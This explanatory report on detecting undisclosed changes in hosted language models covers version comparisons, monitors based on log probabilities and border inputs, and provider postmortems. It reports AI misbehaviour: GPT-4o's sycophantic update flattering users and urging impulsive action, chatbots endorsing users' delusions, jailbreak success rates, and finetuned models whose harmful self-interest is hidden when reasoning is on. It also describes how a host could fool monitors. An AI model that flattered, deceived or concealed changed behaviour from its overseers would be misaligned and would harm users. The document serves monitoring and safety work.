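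The sources also conflict about August. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5 was among the safest models on Spiral-Bench, with over 86 points. The ranking may have used a different model, since OpenAI sells `gpt-5` separately from the chat version. This would explain the conflict, but it is a guess.

The most likely cause of the reversal is an OpenAI update. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to make it respond better to people in distress. On OpenAI's own mental health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the October one. The alias was supposed to point to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT was using, so API customers should have received the update too. Kirgis and colleagues date their runs only to early October, so there is a small chance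 that some came before the update.

The addendum names both versions and dates the ChatGPT update, so the project page for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* is wrong to describe that change as silent. The description is closer to the truth for API customers, because OpenAI's changelog has no entry for `gpt-5-chat-latest` in October 2025, and a customer who relied on the changelog would have missed the change. OpenAI now logs changes to its `chat-latest` alias, most recently on 7 October 2026.

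The update may also have made the model slightly less accurate on short factual questions. Its accuracy on about 4,000 of them went from 46% to 44%. The drop could be chance, but a charity that gives out facts about benefits would want to check.

Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between the API and the ChatGPT app at one point in time. GPT-4o's harmful score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the app, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. Someone who tested the API in August and the app in October could easily have mistaken these differences for drift.

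### One release compared with the next

Other researchers give the same prompts to a model and its successor. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used 726 prompts, half of them with images, in which professional testers tried to get models to produce harmful material. They tried the prompts on four models and later on four newer ones from the same companies. These are the shares of prompts that succeeded:

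| Older and newer model | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 7%, then 27% | 4%, then 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | under 3%, then about 20% | under 3%, then about 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large | 72%, then 50% | 63%, then 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Qwen Omni | 36%, then 35% | 32%, then 34% |

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. Ford and colleagues state overall rises of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, but the rates they report imply rises of about 21 percentage points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude.

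The people judging harm also changed, from 17 annotators in the first phase to 12 in the second. Stricter marking can't fully explain the rises, because Pixtral improved and Qwen barely changed. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests, and a refusal counts as harmless, so some of the rise comes from their answering more often.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to a certain point and had GPT-5.1 judge its next reply. GPT-4 Turbo's replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, 32.3% of the time. This rose to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The rate at which replies discouraged harm rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

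OpenAI's models appeared to become more dangerous from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and then less dangerous from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so testing only two of them could have suggested a steady trend in either direction. The judge agreed with people's labels only 77.9% of the time, but the drop from 50% to 16% is too large to attribute to this disagreement unless the judge was much more lenient with the newer model.

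These studies measure how behavior changes when one model replaces another. Moore and colleagues used dated identifiers, and a customer who had pinned GPT-4o would not have received GPT-5.4's behavior. For customers who use an alias, however, behavior drifts when the model behind the alias is replaced, and these results show how far it can change.

If test prompts are chosen because a model answered them badly, its second attempt will often be better simply because the first was unusually bad. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on selected conversations, and 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behavior. The figure for chatbot replies in the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o had also written, was 86.2%. The researchers expected the gap because they had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly.

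The same could happen if the charity built a regression set from its 20 failures in January. If the assistant fails on each of those questions half the time, the staff will see about ten failures when they run them again, even if nothing has changed. OpenAI's mental health test has a similar problem, because the company built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. As OpenAI points out, the August version's 27.3% is therefore not its success rate in ordinary use.

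### Null tests and known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats a test of model behavior like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, people weigh the same object twice, check the scale against a known weight and state the smallest difference it can detect.

Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of 30 basic questions, each worded six ways, measured self-interest, for instance whether a model would accept more access or resources than its task needed. Another language model sorted the replies.

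In the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, to measure how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. The two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference appeared statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Results from an unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between servers. If a customer tests through an API and can't choose the server, a null test run on one afternoon could therefore understate the noise in a comparison between January and December.

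Kaplan finetuned the models with known weights on 6,000 medical questions, replacing anywhere from none to all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The dose is the share of harmful answers. Kaplan compared the results with those of a model finetuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of finetuning in general.

The smallest detectable drift is the change that a test would notice 80% of the time:

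$$\text{smallest detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between two results. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. With 30 basic questions, the self-interest test could detect a shift of about three points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models.

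By the same formula, if the charity draws two fresh samples of 1,000 questions, it can reliably detect a rise from 2% to about 4%, but not to 3%. Using the same questions both times would probably help somewhat. The charity should also look at each kind of question separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behavior showed no clear change, even though the self-interest score had dropped by about 18 points.

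### Reasoning can hide a change

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. Kaplan tested the same finetuned models both ways. The figures are changes in the share of acceptable answers on the self-interest questions, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
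| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a dose of 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found no change and could have ruled out one larger than about three points. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. The model's measured internal activity had also moved most of the way towards that of the fully harmful version.

A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run at the same dose, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences). Kaplan suggests that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. Rows of meaningless dots in place of reasoning also seemed to hide some of the drop, but that result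 is less certain.

Kaplan deliberately caused these changes in two small models and did not test any provider's updates. It is unknown whether reasoning hides changes as well in the largest models. Moore and colleagues found no clear difference in delusional behavior between GPT-5.4's default setting and high reasoning, but they weren't testing for a hidden change.

Still, the charity should record its reasoning setting with every test and run some of the questions with reasoning off. Otherwise, months of tests could miss a change that appears when someone turns reasoning down to save money. The primes test showed a simpler version of this problem, since GPT-4 did much better when it wrote out its working.

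### How the earlier studies measure up

Chen and colleagues ran something close to a null test by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. Even with the temperature close to zero, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, so most of that change was real. These figures cover one model on one task, so they don't measure the noise in other models or tasks.

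Kaplan's formula gives a rough check on their main results. This table treats the March and June runs as independent samples, which probably makes the test look a little less sensitive than it was, because both versions answered the same questions:

| Test | Questions | Change in points | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes and composites | 1,000 | −33 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 500 | −48 | 7.6 |
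| GPT-4, code as written | 50 | −42 | 23 |
| GPT-4, code with extra text removed | 50 | +18 | 27 |
| GPT-4, sensitive questions answered | 100 | −16 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5, sensitive questions answered | 100 | +6 | 9 |

The large falls are easily statistically significant. The improvement in GPT-4's code is not, although it is more likely than not to be real. GPT-4 solved nine more problems out of 50, which is too few to prove, as some people claim, that it had become better at programming.

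Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations per model. If the August scores were as noisy as the student grades for October, the smallest detectable changes would be about 2.6 for the harmful score and 3.2 for the helpful one. Any pair of August scores with ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior would differ from October's by more than the limit on at least one score, so chance is a poor explanation for the reversal. A second run on the same day or a run of Paech's original software in October would have strengthened the case.

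Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out when the same judge marks both versions. The comparison by Ford and colleagues is weaker on this standard because they changed annotators between phases. They could have asked the second group to re-mark a few hundred of the old answers. If the new annotators had rated those answers as more harmful than the first group did, the difference would have shown how much of the apparent drift came from the annotators.

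## Automatic monitoring for unannounced changes

The charity could mark 1,000 answers again whenever it suspected a change to its model, but that takes a lot of staff time. A program can instead send an endpoint a few tiny requests every hour and raise an alarm when the pattern of replies shifts. This can cost less than three dollars a year. The program detects changes only in the system, not in the facts or the users, and it doesn't check whether answers are right.

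### Why identical requests get different answers

A monitor can't simply check whether today's answer matches yesterday's. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, its answers vary because the computed probabilities differ slightly each time.

Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Language models use far more digits, but they also do billions of additions.

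The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests, because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a user can see different results even when the calculation is exactly repeatable for a given batch, because the same request lands in a different batch each time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason why nearly all endpoints give varying answers. Differences between chips also contribute. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several chips and batch sizes, and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A single different token can change the rest of the answer.

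Servers also save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when another request starts the same way. The charity's conversations all start with the same system prompt, so this would apply to them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 multi-step tasks, sending requests one at a time to rule out effects from batching. Repeated runs matched exactly when reuse was switched off. Reusing saved work changed the output of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at four-bit precision. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

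An operator can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the serving program SGLang that makes results independent of batch size. If the charity ran its own model this way on fixed hardware, a single different answer to an old prompt would be good evidence that something had changed. But the mode slows the server down, and customers of a hosted endpoint can't switch it on.

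Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several hosts of two open models and to their own copies of the models, always taking the most probable token. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the copies, so a monitor that required exact matches would be useless. A monitor has to collect many replies and decide whether two sets of them differ by more than two sets from an unchanged model would in a null test.

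### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a probability of 60% becomes −0.51. If an update lowers the probability to 58%, the model will usually produce the same token, but the log probability falls to −0.54 and a monitor can detect the change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this. It works as follows:

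1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token of output, with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.
2. Repeat this to get a set of replies from before a certain time and an equal set from after it.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Calculate the average gap between the two sets.
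5. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups, calculate the gap again, and repeat many times.

The gap in step 4 is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i|$$

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* before and after. Step 5 is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which replies came first, so the real gap should look like the shuffled ones. If only 1% of shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01 and a change is likely.

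A one-letter prompt is enough because finetuning and quantization usually change all of a model's weights, which affects its replies even to unrelated prompts. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about one percentage point better.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only one step of finetuning. They compared their method with two others: asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and model equality testing, which compares longer passages of text. Accuracy here is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

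| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. But log probabilities did better on very small changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas one in 16 had to be removed for the algebra questions to reveal the change, and half for model equality testing. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a low-compute kind of finetuning that changes the weights much less.

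### How often 189 endpoints changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour, over more than four months in 2025. The monitoring time for all endpoints added up to 42.8 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
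| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |

The changes affected only 29 of the 189 endpoints, so these figures don't support the claim that all providers constantly change the models their customers have pinned. The other 160 had no changes, although the average endpoint was observed for only about 12 weeks. Some of the rates are very uncertain. Fireworks, for example, had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about one to four a year per endpoint if changes arrive at random.

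At the overall average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but none were found. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. This assumes that changes to different endpoints are independent, and the bound would be higher if OpenAI tends to update many models at once. Finding no changes at Hyperbolic is much weaker evidence of a low rate, because there was about a one in five chance of finding none at the average rate.

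Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights stay the same, but a host can change their precision, the software that runs them or the chips. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample. If we count OpenAI, xAI and Azure as the hosts of closed models, the rate was about 1.1 changes a year for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive whether or not a model is open. That seems fair for several of the open-model hosts, but three changes at two companies provide little evidence about closed models.

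One of the three changes was to GPT-4o on Azure. The monitor found no change in the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on OpenAI's endpoint over the same six months. The Azure listing doesn't specify a snapshot, so the difference could come from Microsoft's servers or from an alias that moved to a newer version.

Nobody has confirmed what most of the changes were. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A change at Chutes looked superficial, because the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

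The count could also be too low. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a difference between one day's replies and the next only if it exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Many smaller changes could have gone unflagged. Replies to the prompt "x" would also probably not reveal changes like OpenAI's later fix to image processing in GPT-5.4, or a new safety filter for medical questions.

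### Methods that need only text

The same researchers found that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. According to a March 2025 table by Cai and colleagues, Anthropic did not offer them, so we can't infer anything about Claude from the 0.86 figure.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most probable reply. If two tokens have scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and no others come close, the chance of getting the first at temperature *T* is

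$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If an update raises the first token's score by 0.05, its chance rises to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt, where the first token was already ahead by 1, the same update has no visible effect because the model was already choosing that token practically every time.

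Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and variation between batches make them common enough to use. The researchers sent random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that got more than one answer. They recorded 50 replies to each, then monitored the endpoint by sending five of these prompts three times each. On altered versions of nine small models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

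They also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with about twice as many weights.

Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. This doesn't show that changes have become more common, because the endpoints and the alarm rule were different and 23 days is a short period.

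A broader search found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how thorough it was. The method has trouble with models that reason before they answer. If the provider hides the reasoning, the monitor has no access to the first token. The search failed on two of Amazon's endpoints for this reason.

Model equality testing compares longer answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. They then calculate

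$$D = k_{AA} + k_{BB} - 2k_{AB}$$

where $k_{AA}$ and $k_{BB}$ are the average numbers of matches between answers from the same source, and $k_{AB}$ is the average between answers from different sources. If two answers from one source match in 12 places on average, but answers from different sources match in only 9, *D* is 6. For identical models it should be close to zero, and a permutation test again shows whether the result could be chance. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught quantized and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time.

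In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights. Eleven differed, including every Perplexity endpoint they tested. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Azure's and Together AI's endpoints passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, but the team says it did not share the work with any provider before publication.

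An endpoint can differ from the published weights on its first day and never change afterwards, so 11 out of 31 is not a rate of drift. To look for drift, the charity could compare its endpoint's later answers with its January answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The researchers also generate 100 answers to the same prompt with their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how far down their copy's list of likely tokens each of its tokens appears, then find where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100. If the two models are the same, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A cluster near one end suggests a different model.

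The prompts come from WildChat, so a dishonest host would find them hard to tell from normal traffic. The test was good at detecting hidden instructions that disable a model's safeguards, and moderately good at detecting four-bit quantization. It missed most eight-bit quantization, as did the methods Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared it with. It needs a copy of the model's weights, so it can't be used on GPT or Claude.

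On one live endpoint, model equality testing raised an alarm in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in only 19% of them. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When the researchers put the space back, the alarm rate for model equality testing fell to 21%. The charity's readers would never notice a missing space, but it could matter to a program that reads the answers.

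A newer method works on closed models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly have a model choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or letters. Models choose some options more often than others, and these frequencies identify them fairly well. With 250 requests costing between $0.003 and $0.048 in total, the test detected most swaps among 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, for some models, even minor changes to the settings caused the test to report a swap when the model was the same. If the charity rewrote its system prompt, it would have to record a new reference.

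### Providers who hide a change

Cai and colleagues argue that customers can't rely on any of these tests if a provider is determined to cheat, for example by secretly replacing a model with a quantized version to save money. The researchers trained programs to distinguish text from original models and their eight-bit versions, and the programs did no better than chance. Ordinary benchmarks hardly helped either. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% and its eight-bit version scored 77.8%.

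The host can also mix the genuine model with the eight-bit version. When a fifth of requests went to the eight-bit version, model equality testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it raises false alarms on an unchanged model. A host that recognised the test prompts could also answer them with the genuine model and use the eight-bit version for everybody else, and the prompt "x", sent every hour, would be easy to recognise.

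In the later conference abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and say that natural variation in production defeats methods based on log probabilities. This seems to contradict the results of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, whose method could detect one step of finetuning, but the two groups made different comparisons. Cai and colleagues compared a suspect model with a copy on other hardware, so a different chip could look like a different model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared an endpoint with its own past and averaged over many replies, which removes most of the random variation. Their monitor might well raise an alarm if the provider moved to new chips, and they would count that as a change.

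The two groups also have different providers in mind. The charity is probably most concerned about companies that update their servers without telling anyone, and log probabilities are a good way to detect those updates. They are much weaker evidence when a company tries to fool the monitor. Even honest companies can make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so monitors there could no longer request just one.

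Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can certify what software and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the server's text output per second by less than 3%, but the first token took 16% longer to arrive. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes mathematical proofs that the provider ran the model correctly. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, so the charity can't adopt them alone.

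### What an alarm says about reliability

An alarm doesn't show whether the assistant got better or worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance *D* between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The correlation was moderate, with *D* accounting for about 39% of the variation. Some pairs produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong in different ways. The researchers also used only the size of the accuracy difference, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown which endpoint was better.

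The most sensitive monitors will also report changes that make no practical difference. One step of finetuning can shift a log probability without changing the wording of any letter to a housing officer. The charity also can't use the size of the alarm to calculate the ceiling on its failure rate, because that calculation requires the share of answers whose marks have changed. To find that share, the staff have to rerun their regression set and mark the answers.

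The assistant may have become less reliable even if the monitor raises no alert. A provider could start sending questions about medicines to a different model, or cut long answers short, and the first token after "x" would be the same as before. The charity could add a few prompts on its own topics to the hourly check, but it would still miss changes that affect only the requests it hadn't thought to include.

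## Providers' own reports of changes that went wrong

The charity can use a monitor to detect that an endpoint has changed, but usually only the provider can find out what changed. Providers sometimes publish an account afterwards, typically once many users have complained. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts are detailed but are not a random sample of the changes that go wrong.

### An update that users liked

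On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

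The update changed the model's weights. OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included other changes, such as to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

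Testing changes one at a time can miss how they affect each other. Suppose the charity tries two changes separately and finds that each alters 1% of the assistant's answers. Together they could alter far more than 2%, because the second may have a different effect once the first is in place.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with other users'. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this decision the company's biggest mistake.

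The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the measures in such tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained this way will probably get good ratings even if its advice gets worse.

OpenAI also wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a job than to someone who wants a recipe, so the same update might have caused less trouble with the 2024 mix of requests.

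OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, a user could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again. Test results from Saturday would have been out of date by Monday, while results from the week before would have been roughly valid again on Tuesday.

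OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't actively announced it. It later conceded that its release notes contained too little information.

### Three faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models, none of which involved new weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

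- A routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, which corrupted some of the output. It affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip. It disturbed the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

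Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and each bug produced different symptoms on each, at different rates. The company said that the reports "didn't point to any single cause", and at first they looked like normal variation, because the fault could seem to go away when a user tried again. If the router misdirected requests at random, a Sonnet 4 user who got a bad answer in the worst hour and retried had an 84% chance of having the second request routed correctly.

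If the charity had been using Sonnet 4 in that hour, and the assistant had failed on 10% of misdirected requests instead of the usual 2%, its overall failure rate would have been about 3.3%. Staff who compared a new sample of 1,000 questions with January's results would have had a less than even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The ceiling, which assumes that every affected answer could be wrong, would have risen from 2% to 18%.

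### A product that got worse while the API did not

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained for weeks that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
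| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic's tests did show an effect from the first change. At medium effort, the models did slightly worse but answered much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic thought this a good trade. It announced the new default in a message inside the product, so it had told customers, though perhaps not in those terms, that any old estimate they relied on no longer applied. Users could switch back, but most kept the new setting even after Anthropic made the choice easier to see. The company reversed the change when enough users said they would rather wait for better answers.

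The bug was much harder to find. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation so it can later see why it took each step. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when users returned to a session after more than an hour, to save them money. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn and left only the latest block. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd decisions.

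The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It took effect only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. After the investigation began, Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. A typical regression set would miss a bug like this because it sends questions one after another and never leaves a session idle, as a caseworker might do partway through a letter.

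The third change resembles the one in the charity's story, where someone rewrote the system prompt to get shorter answers. Anthropic told Claude to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

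InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss to an overly narrow set of tests. The number of tasks also matters. If a model normally passes 80% of tasks and the drop was three percentage points, then by Kaplan's formula two independent runs would need about 2,800 tasks each to detect it reliably.

A single test could also have missed the problems because of its timing. None of the three changes was active from 10 to 16 April, after the bug fix and before the prompt edit. A customer who ran a test on 12 April because of the complaints might have found nothing wrong and concluded that the complaints were unfounded.

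Anthropic says the API was unaffected throughout, so an hourly monitor on the API would have raised no alarm. A customer calling the API from their own software could have kept relying on an estimate for Opus 4.6, but that estimate was wrong for most of six weeks for someone using the same model through Claude Code.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, with less reasoning. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of this, and some of the same patterns could appear if Laurenzo's projects had become harder. Still, the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found, and the charity could keep similar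 logs.

### Complaints without one main cause

OpenAI also received a wave of complaints about its coding tool Codex in autumn 2025. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September, although the Codex team saw no sign of a problem in its own use of the tool or in its main statistics. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

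It did find several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model can choose sometimes made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, once from English to Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The charity would never notice a fault that rare, but in a hospital that allows one dangerous error in 10,000 requests, it could cause up to 25 times the allowed number.

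Part of the decline probably came from how people used the tool. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it and start again from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance falls with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions included at least one. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which complicated their setups, and the model performed better with simple setups in the team's tests. So average quality could have fallen somewhat even if OpenAI had changed neither the model nor the servers.

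The team also published a list of changes that turned out to be harmless, which companies rarely do. Two months of edits to the prompts had not made the results worse, and neither had web search. An update that added two line breaks around the description of the model's tools had no effect on performance.

### Edits that went around the tests

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked about. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics.

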